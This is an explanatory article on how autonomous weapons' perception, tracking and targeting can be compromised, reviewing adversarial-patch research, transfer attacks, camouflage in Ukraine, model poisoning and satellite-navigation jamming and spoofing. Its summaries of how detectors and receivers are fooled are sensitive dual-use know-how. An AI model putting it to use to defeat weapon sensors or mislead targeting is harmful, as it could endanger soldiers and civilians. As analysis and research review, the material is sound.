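# Adversarial Compromise of Autonomous Weapon Perception and Targeting Systems

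## How an autonomous weapon finds a target, and what counts as compromise

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Its perception system consists of sensors and software that turn raw signals into detected, classified and tracked objects. Other software picks a target from these objects and steers the weapon towards it. Adversarial compromise is an opponent's deliberate interference with any part of this process, whether by changing what reaches the sensors, corrupting the software or seizing the controls. Armies deceived each other's observers long before computers existed, but perception software may now be a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training examples rather than rules written by a programmer. Learned models can fail on inputs that a person would interpret easily.

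### The US definitions

Much of the policy debate uses definitions from the US military. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) classes a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". This includes operator-supervised autonomous weapon systems, where an operator watches and can call off the attack. A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific target group, but "any tank of a given model" does not, so a weapon that can carry out an instruction to attack any tank of that model is autonomous.

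A semi-autonomous weapon may, by itself, acquire, track and identify potential targets, cue them to the operator, rank the ones the operator has selected, time the shot and home in on the target. Even some "fire and forget" missiles that lock on only after launch belong to this class, provided that the crew's tactics make it as likely as possible that the seeker will have only the chosen targets in view when it switches on. The same missile could therefore count as semi-autonomous or autonomous depending on how a crew uses it. This classification matters less to an opponent than to a lawyer, since a homing seeker can be deceived whether or not a person approved the target first.

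People often misremember what the policy requires. Before the 2023 revision, the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, pointed out in *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* that the directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a "human in the loop". The 2023 text requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which allows weapons to choose their own targets once senior officials have approved the weapons.

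The directive's definitions may be about to change. Ashton Carter issued the first version of the directive in November 2012 as deputy secretary of defense (Congressional Research Service, 2026). *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the department 90 days to update it. That period ended on 3 September, and it is unclear whether a new version has come out. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, complains that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. CSIS, in *Defining Autonomy*, wants the term to cover the software that commands a drone or missile as well as the weapon itself, arguing that targets are increasingly chosen in that software.

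### One engagement, stage by stage

Suppose a force sends out a loitering munition to look for armoured vehicles along a stretch of road. A loitering munition is a small aircraft that circles over an area and dives on what it finds. Real designs merge or reorder the stages below, but most have to perform all of them.

The aircraft's camera, infrared imager or radar produces arrays of numbers many times a second, while its satellite-navigation receiver and motion sensors supply its position and heading. These data go, with time stamps, to a detector, which searches each frame for regions that might contain an object and gives each region a score *s*. If *s* is at or above a threshold *τ*, the region goes forward as a detection; otherwise the system discards it. A lower threshold misses fewer vehicles but accepts more rocks and shadows. A hypothetical detector that raises a false alarm in one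 frame out of a thousand, at ten frames a second, would report a false vehicle about every 100 seconds, so no sensible designer would let a single detection trigger an attack.

Classification attaches a label to each detection, usually as a set of probabilities, such as 0.9 for tank, 0.07 for truck and 0.03 for bus. In many common designs, the probabilities must add up to one across the classes in the training data. If the object belongs to none of those classes, as a combine harvester would here, the classifier still divides the full probability among tank, truck and bus unless the designers have added a way to reject unfamiliar objects.

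The tracker then links detections from one frame to the next. In the standard method it predicts where an object should be by now, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and corrects by a fraction of the difference:

new estimate = prediction + *K* × (measurement − prediction)

where *K* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the measurement is more trustworthy than the prediction. The output is a track, which has a position, a speed, a label and a history. Tracking removes many momentary errors, because a shadow that looks like a tank in one frame seldom does so for five seconds. It does nothing about an error that persists.

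Sensor fusion combines readings from several sensors into one estimate of what is present and where. A simple version weights each sensor by the inverse of its squared error. If a radar measures the range to a vehicle as 1,000 metres, give or take 10, and a camera measures it as 1,030, give or take 20, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and the fused range is 1,006 metres. Its error is about 9 metres, smaller than either sensor's alone, as long as the stated errors are accurate and the two sensors' errors are independent.

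Target selection compares the resulting tracks with the weapon's instructions, which specify the classes it may attack, the area and time limit for attacks, and what it must avoid. In the US scheme, this step separates autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons. The Department of Defense directive also requires a system to break off or get further input from the operator if it cannot complete an engagement within the intended time and place. If the weapon selects a track, the guidance system steers it towards an aim point, which is updated from the seeker until impact. The steering may follow equations written by an engineer or a learned control policy, a rule that maps what the system perceives to what it does next.

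Each stage works from the previous stage's output. The selection software receives only a list of tracks, so if an earlier stage has mislabeled a bus as a tank, the software can work correctly and still select the bus. The stages can also be spread across several machines. Ukraine's battlefield management software, Delta, takes in drone video, commercial satellite imagery, data from acoustic detectors and reports that civilians send through chatbots, according to CSIS. A false report that enters Delta may reach a weapon whose own sensors are working correctly.

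### What forces have fielded by 2026

The oldest autonomous weapons are defensive. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team that wrote the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that countries have had air and missile defences with automated modes since at least the 1980s, for threats that arrive too fast for people to handle. A US warship's crew can switch on such a mode and let it find and shoot down incoming missiles. Scharre adds that forces have not used these modes widely in combat. Decades of service have therefore produced less evidence about how they behave under attack than one might expect.

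The degree of autonomy in offensive drones is harder to establish. Scharre describes the tens of thousands of drones at the front in Ukraine as mostly remotely controlled. CSIS similarly reports that a typical strike by one small drone takes three to six people, though automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine. But CSIS is inconsistent about full autonomy. It says that nobody has fielded true end-to-end autonomy on the platform itself, with Russia's V2U drone coming closest, but several pages later it says that Russia "is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine".

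The conflict may come partly from different definitions. CSIS defines end-to-end autonomy as a machine's ability to take a goal, plan its own route, navigate without satellite signals, find and identify a target, and choose how to strike it. The US directive's definition covers only selecting and engaging targets, so a drone could meet it without meeting the CSIS one. Still, the more cautious statement is the better guide, because the stronger one appears in a passage urging the United States to start experimenting sooner and has no trial or incident to support it.

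A Swedish case raises the same difficulty. Amir (2026), in *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it*, reports that a drone chose and bombed its target using a map that a person had drawn. If the map only marked the area to search, the drone was autonomous under the directive. If someone had marked the target on it, the drone was semi-autonomous, and the headline overstates its autonomy. Either way, a successful demonstration is evidence that the function exists, but not of how well it would work against someone trying to defeat it.

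The United States is clearly moving toward more autonomous weapons, but few details are public. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a new command for unmanned forces is due to reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The Government Accountability Office, the congressional watchdog, included projects for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage in a survey for an October 2026 report, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). But the Pentagon has disclosed little about which weapons have gone through the directive's review, according to *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (DefenseScoop, 2026). Outsiders therefore know far more about how research models fail than about how fielded weapons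 do.

### What the opponent touches

The simplest way to sort the methods of compromise is by the thing that the opponent changes.

| Method | What the opponent touches | What the opponent does |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | The scene | Changes how a real object appears, so that the perception system misses or mislabels it |
| Decoy | The scene | Puts out a false object or source that resembles a target |
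| Jamming | The signal | Drowns out a signal so that the receiver cannot use it |
| Spoofing | The signal | Supplies a false signal that the receiver accepts as true |
| Poisoning | The model | Corrupts training data or a model before deployment so that it later fails in a way the opponent wants |
| Takeover | The command path | Gains command of the weapon, or changes its software or instructions |

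Evasion, decoys, jamming and spoofing usually change objects or signals in the world and leave the weapon's software unchanged. Poisoning and takeover alter the system itself. Poisoning happens before deployment and may stay dormant for a long time, whereas takeover can happen in mid-flight. A corrupt supplier could do either, so the classification depends on what changed. A model that now mislabels certain objects has been poisoned, while a hidden way to send the weapon orders counts as takeover.

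Much of the research concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a learned model give a wrong output. For a model *f* and an image *x* with correct label *y*, an adversarial example is an altered image *x′*, within some limit on how far it may differ from *x*, for which *f*(*x′*) ≠ *y*. The limit might allow a tiny change to every pixel or any change within one small patch. In a targeted attack, the attacker wants a particular wrong answer *t*, so that *f*(*x′*) = *t*, which is generally harder to achieve than an arbitrary error. Many experiments alter the image file directly. An opponent in the field has no access to the file, and any change must survive the effects of weather, distance, viewing angle and the sensor itself, so laboratory results on files do not automatically carry over.

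Results also depend on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack assumes full knowledge of the model, including its internal parameters. A black-box attack is made without access to the internals, although the attacker may be able to observe outputs or experiment on a similar model. Many realistic cases lie in between, such as when an opponent knows the make of sensor or has recovered a crashed drone. White-box experiments give defenders some idea of the worst case, but little idea of how often a real opponent could achieve it. An attacker may also learn over time. An adaptive adversary studies the defence and changes method in response, and under the Department of Defense directive, weapons are expected to work against such opponents.

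### Four outcomes

The same method can have different outcomes. The weapon may miss a target that is there. It may attack a false target, such as a dummy or a patch of empty ground. It may attack a wrong target, meaning a real person or object that its users never meant to harm, such as a bus or a friendly vehicle. Or someone else may take control of the weapon, and could then cause any of the other three outcomes or simply land it.

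Missing a target, attacking a false one and attacking the wrong one differ in severity and call for different evidence. A missed target can make the mission fail and may lead to the deaths of soldiers who were counting on it. Attacking a false target wastes a munition and reveals that the attacker is nearby. Legal and political debate is mostly about attacks on the wrong target. The directive calls these unintended engagements, which means the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to target. Read literally, the term also covers a strike on a dummy, but not a failure to engage a real target. A weapon that never fired would therefore have no unintended engagements, but the Department of Defense explains that minimising failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

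An experiment in which people hide from a detector therefore provides evidence about missed targets and very little else. Hiding a tank from a detector is different from making the detector classify a school bus as a tank, and evidence for the first doesn't by itself support claims about the second.

### Hard cases

If a weapon attacks an inflatable decoy tank realistic enough to fool a trained soldier looking at the same picture, the opponent has compromised the engagement. But the classifier has worked as designed, since the decoy does look like a tank. A useful test is whether a competent person with the same sensor data would make the same mistake. If so, the weakness is in the data, and a different kind of sensor might help, but a better model or a human reviewer would not. If the person would spot the deception immediately, the weakness is in the model.

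Ordinary camouflage is a similar case. A net over a vehicle is evasion in the broad sense, because someone changed the scene to avoid detection. It is not an adversarial example in the strict sense if the people who hung it meant to fool human eyes, even though a learned detector may also miss the vehicle. Counting every such miss would exaggerate the number of successful attacks on AI, because nets hid vehicles from human observers long before anyone trained a detector. The interesting misses are those where a person can still plainly see the vehicle in the image the model received.

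The best-known story in this area passes that test. It comes from Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), whose source is Phil Root of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA's Squad X programme was developing a system to warn a squad of people approaching through complex urban terrain. According to Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box*, a squad of marines walked around in front of the system for six days to provide training data. On the seventh day Root challenged them to get close enough to touch the robot without being detected. Business Insider's *Marines fooled a DARPA robot by hiding in a cardboard box* (2023) adds that the robot stood in the middle of a traffic circle. Two marines somersaulted for 300 metres, two more shuffled up under a cardboard box, giggling audibly, and another held up pieces of a fir tree. The system detected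 none of the eight marines.

According to Scharre, the model had learned to detect people walking, and these people were not walking. This is an example of distributional shift, in which the inputs in use differ from the inputs in training. In the terms above, it was evasion by physical means, and the outcome was a missed target. It was also a black-box attack, but the marines were unusually well informed. The model had been trained on data collected from them, so they knew better than most opponents would what that data covered.

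The story is of little use as a measurement. It involves eight people, one day and one prototype, with no published detection rates, and the system was a sensor for situational awareness, not a weapon. The press accounts all trace back to the same book, so they don't corroborate one another. A DARPA spokesperson told Business Insider that this was an early prototype and that the next experiment "exceeded expectations in a far more challenging environment". The spokesperson gave no figures but did not dispute the result. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the trial does not indicate what AI could do in 2023, and it is even weaker evidence about 2026. The story does show that people with no technical skill or equipment could beat a detector within a day, using tricks that would not have fooled a human sentry, because they had a reason to look for what its developers had left out.

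The last awkward case involves no opponent, though on a screen a false track from a software fault can look just like one from a spoofed signal. In September 1983, a new Soviet satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, thought there were about even odds that the alarm was real. But an attack with only five missiles made no sense to him and ground radars detected nothing, so he reported a malfunction. Scharre tells this story in an interview with 80,000 Hours, where he also mentions the 2003 friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot air-defence batteries, which he classes as accidents.

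The Department of Defense uses one word, "failure", for everything from coding errors and human mistakes to jamming, decoys and infiltration of the supply chain. That makes sense for engineers, who have to prevent a bad engagement whatever its cause. It works less well for judging resistance to attack, because testers can try to estimate how often accidents happen, but an opponent looks for the conditions that make the weapon fail and then recreates them. An incident should count as compromise only when there is evidence of an opponent's act, such as a recording of the false transmission or an altered file, though a munition that destroys itself on impact may leave no such evidence.

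## Attacks on image recognition

Outsiders can study image recognition more easily than any other part of an engagement, because anyone can obtain an object detector, a set of training images and a camera. According to *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues published by the US research institute RAND, researchers published thousands of papers on fooling learned models between 2013 and 2020. Few of those papers concern anything like a weapon. *Securing (vision-based) autonomous systems* (Lopez Pellicer, Angelov and Suri, 2025) reviewed 237 papers and classed only 19 as work on attacks against autonomous systems such as driverless cars and robots.

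### How a model can be both wrong and confident

A classifier computes a raw score *z* for each class and then turns the scores into probabilities. The usual formula for class *k* is

*p*ₖ = exp(*z*ₖ) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + … + exp(*z*ₙ))

When only two classes are serious candidates, such as tank and truck, their probabilities depend only on the gap between their scores. A gap of 2 gives the leading class a probability of 0.88, and a gap of 5 gives it 0.993. The formula does not account for whether the image resembles anything in the training data. A probability of 0.99 therefore means that one class scored much higher than the others, not that the label has a 99% chance of being right. Engineers can adjust the probabilities to match the observed error rate, but the match holds only for the kind of image they checked.

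Small alterations can change the scores a lot because an image contains so many numbers. A colour picture 800 pixels square has 1.92 million. Suppose a barely visible change to any one of them moves the gap between the tank and truck scores by 0.00001. If all the changes push the same way, the gap moves by about 19, which is more than enough to turn a confident "tank" into a confident "truck". If the changes are random, most cancel out and the gap typically moves by about 0.01. A real model is not a simple sum, so this is only a rough picture, but it explains why a calculated pattern can ruin a model's accuracy when random noise of the same strength hardly affects it.

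Many detectors give each image region a separate score for whether it contains any object. An attacker who wants to hide a vehicle only has to push that score below the detection threshold. To make the model label a bus as a tank, the attacker has to keep the object score high and also make the model choose that specific wrong label.

### The formal definition

To make the limit on an adversarial example exact, write the image *x* as a list of numbers and the altered image as *x* + *δ*. If the model *f* is right about *x*, the altered image is an adversarial example when

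‖*δ*‖ ≤ *ε* and *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*)

Here ‖*δ*‖ is the size of the alteration and *ε* is the largest size allowed. *Toward Inherently Robust VLMs Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025) defines attacks on driverless cars this way. The model must be right about the original image, since otherwise every ordinary mistake would count as a successful attack.

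The definition also needs a way to measure *δ*. For a faint alteration of the whole image, a common measure is the largest change to any single number. For a sticker or a painted panel, the limit is on the area it covers, and *δ* must be zero outside that area. In both cases, the underlying requirement is that a person looking at the picture would still give the right answer, but this is harder to write down, so *ε* is used in its place. A garish panel on a car roof can meet that requirement, because anyone can see both the panel and the car.

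A detector's answer is a list of objects. Hiding something from it means that the list comes back without that object or, in the extreme case, empty. For a physical attack there is no single altered image. The camera takes *n* pictures of the altered object, from various distances and angles, and the result is a rate:

success rate = (number of pictures in which the model errs) / *n*

An attack's success rate depends as much on the choice of pictures as on the attack itself. A pattern might work in 90% of pictures taken at 5 metres and in none taken at 50, and a researcher could truthfully report either figure.

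### From image files to printed objects

In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small to see could make a network mislabel images with high confidence, as Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) recount in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. The usual example is a picture of a school bus that a model labelled an ostrich. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and two co-authors found that even simple, quickly computed changes could cause such errors.

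These early attacks took place entirely inside image files. In 2016 Alexey Kurakin and colleagues printed altered pictures, photographed them with a phone and gave the photographs to a classifier. The attack still worked, but less well. In July 2017 Jiajun Lu and colleagues found that such attacks weakened at different angles and distances, and called one of their papers *No need to worry about adversarial examples in object detection in autonomous vehicles*. Later that year, a group at MIT made solid objects that a classifier misidentified from many angles, including a 3D-printed turtle that it classified as a rifle.

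In December 2017, Tom Brown and colleagues introduced the adversarial patch, a printed pattern that can fool a classifier in almost any scene. In 2019, Simen Thys and two colleagues extended this to detectors, hiding people from one with a patterned piece of cardboard.

The turtle is unusual because it produced a specific wrong answer that a weapon might act on. Most later research on detectors is about hiding things, which at worst makes a weapon miss its target. In *Adversarial Machine Learning Poses a New Threat to National Security*, an article from AFCEA, a US association for military communications, Elie Alhajjar of the Army Cyber Institute imagines satellite images of students in a schoolyard being misread as moving tanks. Alhajjar's real examples are much milder. One is the ostrich, and in another, MIT researchers got a classifier to label machine guns as a helicopter. There is very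 little public evidence that an opponent could use a pattern to make a weapon attack a bus.

### The TNO study

The main public test on military vehicles is reported in *Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type* (2024), by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf of TNO, the Dutch organisation for applied scientific research. The study used a public archive of video intended for developing target-recognition software. The archive shows seven Soviet-designed military vehicles, including a T-72 tank and a BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicle, plus a pickup truck and an SUV. Cameras filmed each vehicle driving round a circle 100 metres across, in visible light by day and in infrared by day and night. They filmed from a series of distances, and the study used the footage taken from 1,000 to 4,500 metres.

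The team trained detectors on this footage using YOLOv3, a design from a popular family of fast detectors. They then computed a single faint pattern and laid it over every frame to try to make the detector report nothing. They measured the effect in mean average precision (mAP), a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there.

In the important tests, the team tried the pattern on distances or vehicles they had not used to make it. In one test, they made the pattern from footage at 1,500 metres only and tried it at the seven other distances. In another, they made it from footage of two vehicles, the BMP-2 and the SUV, and tried it on the other seven. The medians in the table below come from the study's results for each distance or vehicle.

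| Footage | New to the pattern | mAP without pattern | mAP with pattern | Mean reduction | Median reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infrared, day | Seven distances | 0.55 | 0.07 | 89% | 90% |
| Infrared, day | Seven vehicles | 0.62 | 0.02 | 97% | 97% |
| Infrared, night | Seven vehicles | 0.63 | 0.08 | 87% | 89% |
| Visible light, day | Seven vehicles | 0.70 | 0.19 | 75% | 78% |

In their abstract, van Lier and colleagues report a median reduction of more than 95% for both new distances and new vehicles, but their detailed results support this only for new vehicles in daytime infrared. The effect is still large throughout the table, and the calculated pattern clearly caused it, since random noise of the same strength lowered mAP by less than 1% and a scrambled version of the pattern lowered it by 16%.

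Some of the percentage reductions overstate the pattern's effect because the detector already performed poorly without it. At 4,500 metres the pattern reduced mAP by 100%, but only from 0.10 to zero. For one military vehicle, an MT-LB towing a gun, mAP fell from 0.11 to zero. A fall in mAP also does not measure the share of vehicles missed. In a preliminary run, a fainter pattern cut mAP from 0.59 to 0.16, but the detector still found 37% of the vehicles, compared with 70% without any pattern. With the final pattern, it found 4%.

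The pattern worked across vehicles and distances but mostly failed on footage from a different camera or time of day. A pattern made for daytime infrared lowered mAP by 39% at night and by 29% in visible light. One made for visible light lowered it by 7% in daytime infrared and by 2% at night.

The study's attack was white-box, meaning the team had complete knowledge of the model. The team altered the data between the camera and the detector and did not paint or attach anything to a vehicle. A real attacker would need both knowledge of the model's internals and access to the weapon's video stream, which makes this attack a form of takeover rather than camouflage. Van Lier and colleagues consider such an attack unlikely in most cases, given the layers of security around military systems. An attacker with that access might have no need for a subtle pattern. Zhang and colleagues note that someone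 inside the network could launch more destructive attacks, and *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) concludes that, given access, ordinary cyber attacks on an AI system are often more practical than mathematical ones.

The choice of detector also limits the study. YOLOv3 dates from 2018, and the Dutch team do not know how their pattern would do against more accurate detectors or ones that combine several frames. The pattern could not work on software that finds moving objects without deep learning. The footage contains no rain or haze, and it all comes from one archive in which every vehicle drives the same kind of circle. The pattern was therefore tested on new vehicles and distances, but not on a new style of filming. The study is good evidence that an attacker who had already broken into the camera feed could use one pattern to stop a detector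 from finding vehicles that were not used to make the pattern. It does not show that anyone could hide a tank from a drone without that access.

### Printed patterns seen from the air

Du and colleagues, at two Australian universities, laid printed patterns on the roofs of three real cars, or on the ground around them. They filmed the cars from the tenth floor of a building, about 40 metres up, and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector was again YOLOv3, trained on overhead pictures of cars, and the team again knew everything about it. They also made the patterns using earlier pictures of the street and car park where they filmed.

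They report that the object score fell by 25% to 85%, depending on the car and the conditions, although the largest reduction in their table of results is 80%. A 25% reduction would probably not have hidden the car, since it would lower a score of 0.9 to 0.67, still above the team's threshold of 0.5. An 80% reduction would lower the same score to 0.18. Both results came from the white car, whose score fell by 72% in sunshine and 80% in shade on the street, but by only 25% in sunshine in the car park.

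The outdoor trials don't show how much of this effect came from the calculated pattern and how much from covering part of a car with something unusual, because Du and colleagues didn't print any random patterns for comparison. They did try random patterns in their computer tests, where these lowered the object score by 22% to 51%.

In computer tests reported by Woo and Lee (2026) in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, the detector's mAP was 56% on unaltered pictures, 20% with a random pattern on the roof and 6% with the calculated one. Woo and Lee conclude that the calculated pattern was mainly responsible for the loss, but by this measure the random pattern accounts for about 36 of the 50 points. They also describe printing patterns and filming cars from above, but their table of outdoor results cites Du and colleagues and repeats their numbers,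 so the two papers contain only one field trial.

Both papers report that patterns around the car lowered the object score more than patterns on its roof in computer tests, but less outdoors. Woo and Lee suggest that this is because a roof pattern moves with the car, whereas a ground pattern depends on exact placement. This is plausible, but the reversal also depends on the measure. When measured by mAP, the roof pattern was already slightly more effective in Woo and Lee's computer tests. Even so, a tester who ranks threats by computer simulation alone may prepare for the wrong one.

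Practical constraints weaken attacks further. *Texture- and Shape-based Adversarial Attacks for Overhead Image Vehicle Detection* (Yeghiazaryan, Namburu and colleagues, 2024), a project of Carnegie Mellon University and the US Army Research Laboratory, tested changes to the surface and shape of vehicles against three kinds of detector and found that more practical changes tended to be less effective. Academic papers usually report their best result, which may depend on changes that an army would find impractical.

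Infrared cameras respond to heat rather than colour, so a pattern that is only ink on paper may be invisible to them, but researchers have found ways around this. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) reports a 92.59% success rate in physical tests against infrared detection of pedestrians, along with computer tests on nine detectors. *CDUPatch* (2025) describes a pattern on a car roof that kept detectors from finding the car in both visible light and infrared as the viewing angle changed. The paper describes this part of its evaluation as qualitative and reports that the effect varies with physical conditions. The patterns in the Dutch study transferred poorly between sensors, but each was made for one sensor, and *CDUPatch* is evidence that an attacker who plans for two can sometimes fool both.

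### Models the attacker has not seen

An attacker who lacks the target model can build a substitute, design an attack against it and hope that the attack transfers, meaning that it also works on the target. Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective such attacks become when the attacker knows less. They trained a small classifier that correctly labelled about 73% of a standard set of everyday pictures, then attacked it with five levels of knowledge. With full knowledge, they reduced its accuracy to 8%. Without the training data or the model's design, they still reduced it to 18%, or to 20% when they also blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an attacker with a different camera.

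Secrecy protected the defender very little in this test, but the test used small pictures and a simple model, and the paper warns that results will vary from case to case. The test was also entirely digital. Outdoors, an attack on an unknown model would lose some strength in the transfer and some in the printing, and neither loss can be estimated from the other.

Early attacks on detectors transferred less well. In Du and colleagues' survey of earlier research, attacks made for YOLOv2 did poorly against YOLOv3 and against Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design. Newer attacks seem to do better. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) reports success across YOLO versions 2 to 9, and in both directions between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) tested patterns on computer-generated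 people against several YOLO versions that were not used to make the patterns. Average precision was about 0.37 lower than with ordinary patterns of the same kind, which are a fairer comparison than plain clothing. New versions of a detector do not automatically fix old weaknesses, although an average drop of 0.37 is far from making people invisible to the detector.

Vision-language models may be a bigger change. These models take a picture and a written question and answer in words, and they learn from far more varied data than a typical detector. MohajerAnsari and colleagues adapted six of them to recognise traffic signs, choose a steering direction and detect vehicles, and tested them against three published attacks: shadows on signs, dirty-looking patches on the road and camouflage on cars. Conventional models lost between 33 and 73 percentage points of accuracy. The reported average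 loss for vision-language models was under 8%, but the detailed results average a little over 8 points, and one model lost 15.8 points on traffic signs. The best of the six lost less than half a point on steering and vehicle detection, but 13 points on signs.

The vision-language models may have resisted the three attacks only because the attacks were designed against conventional models and did not transfer. The experiment included no attempt to design an attack against a vision-language model, as an adaptive adversary would. The steering and vehicle pictures also came from a driving simulator. Speed is another obstacle to using these models in a weapon. One took 851 milliseconds per picture on a data-centre processor and a newer one took 80, and running such models on the hardware inside a vehicle remains difficult, according to the paper. All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these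 times are weak evidence of how fast models from late 2026 would run.

### Distance, angle, weather and motion

Researchers have measured distance better than any other difference between laboratory and field conditions, and it usually favours the defender. Zhang and colleagues attached printed patterns to a Jeep, drove it around a remote property and filmed it from a drone at heights of up to 400 feet. They had full knowledge of the three detectors they used. In computer tests, the patterns cut detection almost to zero. Outdoors, the patterns confused the detectors at low altitude, sometimes making one Jeep look like two objects, but stopped working above roughly 100 feet (30 metres) because the camera could no longer resolve them.

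The Australian team got results at 40 and 60 metres, so 30 metres is not a general limit. The effect depends on how many pixels the pattern fills, and that varies with the camera as well as the height. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) reports the same trend at shorter range in 540 photographs of printed patterns, with average precision rising from 60% to 85% as the camera moved back to 9 metres. Some work described as physical takes place much closer. The physical test in *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (2026) used a pattern on a bottle between 40 and 54 centimetres from the camera. The detector gave the original bottle the wrong label, but with two new bottles it still reported a bottle, though in the wrong place.

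From the Jeep trial, RAND concludes that attacks designed to hide objects pose less risk to US forces than academic research implies. It estimates that an opponent would need patterns at least the size of football fields to hide objects from surveillance aircraft many kilometres away. The conclusion is convincing for surveillance aircraft but less so for a loitering munition, which flies into its target and so passes through distances at which its sensor can still resolve a pattern. The trial used footage from fixed height ranges rather than along an attack path, so it does not show whether a pattern could break an approaching munition's lock.

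Researchers have studied viewing angle less. In the 540 photographs, the attacks were strongest within about 30 degrees of head-on, where the defended detectors' average precision was 30% to 50% lower than at other angles. A person who carries a pattern cannot choose where the camera will be, so a success rate measured from the front would overstate the protection the pattern gives.

The effect of weather on these attacks is mostly assumed. Du and colleagues filmed in sun and shade but added rain, snow and fog by computer, which reduced the effect of the roof pattern in the street scene from 71% to 62%. Bad weather also harms the detector. In Woo and Lee's tests, simulated weather lowered mAP from 56% to 34% with no pattern present. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, tested newer detectors on stop signs at the US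 National Institute of Standards and Technology. They found that fog and low sun did the most damage, and that errors grew with distance. Their results come mainly from simulation, with some checks on a real vehicle, and the obstructions they studied were not patterns calculated to fool a detector. Fog may weaken a pattern and still help hide the person using it, so weapons are not necessarily safer in bad weather even if it spoils attacks.

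Motion made little difference in the one trial that reported it separately. For the grey car on the street, the roof pattern lowered the object score by 75% when the car was parked and 66% when it was moving. For the white car, the difference was smaller. But the camera was on a building, whereas a munition shakes, turns and accelerates, which may blur its images. The Jeep trial used a moving drone and a moving vehicle, but its report does not separate the effect of motion from that of height.

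Repeated frames are supposed to be the defender's great advantage, since an attack has to succeed again and again. Zhang and colleagues calculate that even if a pattern worked 99% of the time, the detector would still identify the vehicle correctly once every 3.3 seconds. At 30 frames a second this is

1 / (30 × 0.01) ≈ 3.3 seconds

They consider this enough for clever software to follow the vehicle. That seems optimistic. If a tracker needs three detections within a second before it starts a track, a 1% chance of detection per frame gives it about a 0.3% chance of starting one in any given second. If the pattern worked in only 70% of frames, the tracker would almost certainly succeed within a second. The calculation also treats frames as independent, but two frames taken a thirtieth of a second apart show nearly the same picture, so a pattern that fools the detector in one will probably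 fool it in the next. Judging the attack against a real tracker requires knowing how long such runs of errors last, which a success rate per frame doesn't measure.

The nearest thing to a field test of these attacks is happening on roads in Russian-held Ukraine. Chapple reported in *Zebra Trucks* (June 2026) that Russian forces were painting vehicles with vivid stripes, like the dazzle camouflage of First World War ships, to counter Ukrainian drones that use AI. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, told Radio Free Europe/Radio Liberty that the stripes push a truck "out of distribution", so that it no longer resembles the pictures the classifier learned from. Humphreys expects any one design to stop working soon, presumably once Ukraine has retrained its software on pictures of striped trucks. Novak (2026), in the Croatian newspaper article *Ovako odsad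 izgledaju ruska vojna vozila*, adds that many people doubt the tactic works, because human operators still take part in the key decisions. A person would find a striped truck easier to spot. Neither army appears to have published a comparison of how often drones hit striped and plain trucks on the same roads, which would be needed to settle the question.

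## False signals, decoys and sensor fusion

Russian forces paint stripes on trucks because some Ukrainian drones now recognise targets by themselves. Armies want such drones partly because jamming cuts off the radio signals that other drones need. Jamming and spoofing (sending false signals) can also affect radar and control links, but interference with satellite navigation is the best documented publicly because airline crews encounter it too and report it.

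### How a receiver gets lost or misled

A satellite-navigation receiver finds its position by timing radio signals. Each satellite broadcasts its own location and the time of sending, and the receiver multiplies the travel time by the speed of light to get a distance. The receiver's clock is always slightly wrong, which shifts every distance by the same amount. For satellite *i* the receiver therefore solves

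*ρ*ᵢ = ‖*x* − *s*ᵢ‖ + *c* × *b*

where *ρ*ᵢ is the measured distance, *s*ᵢ the satellite's location, *x* the receiver's position, *b* its clock error and *c* the speed of light. The position has three coordinates and the clock error is a fourth unknown, so the receiver needs at least four satellites. A timing error of a millionth of a second changes a distance by 300 metres.

GPS satellites orbit about 20,000 kilometres up, and their signals are extremely faint by the time they reach the ground, so a much weaker transmitter nearby can bury them in noise. A jammed receiver cannot measure its distances to the satellites, and it usually reports that it has lost the signal or that its position is uncertain. A spoofed receiver still measures distances and solves the equations correctly, but it gets the wrong position and may report that everything is normal.

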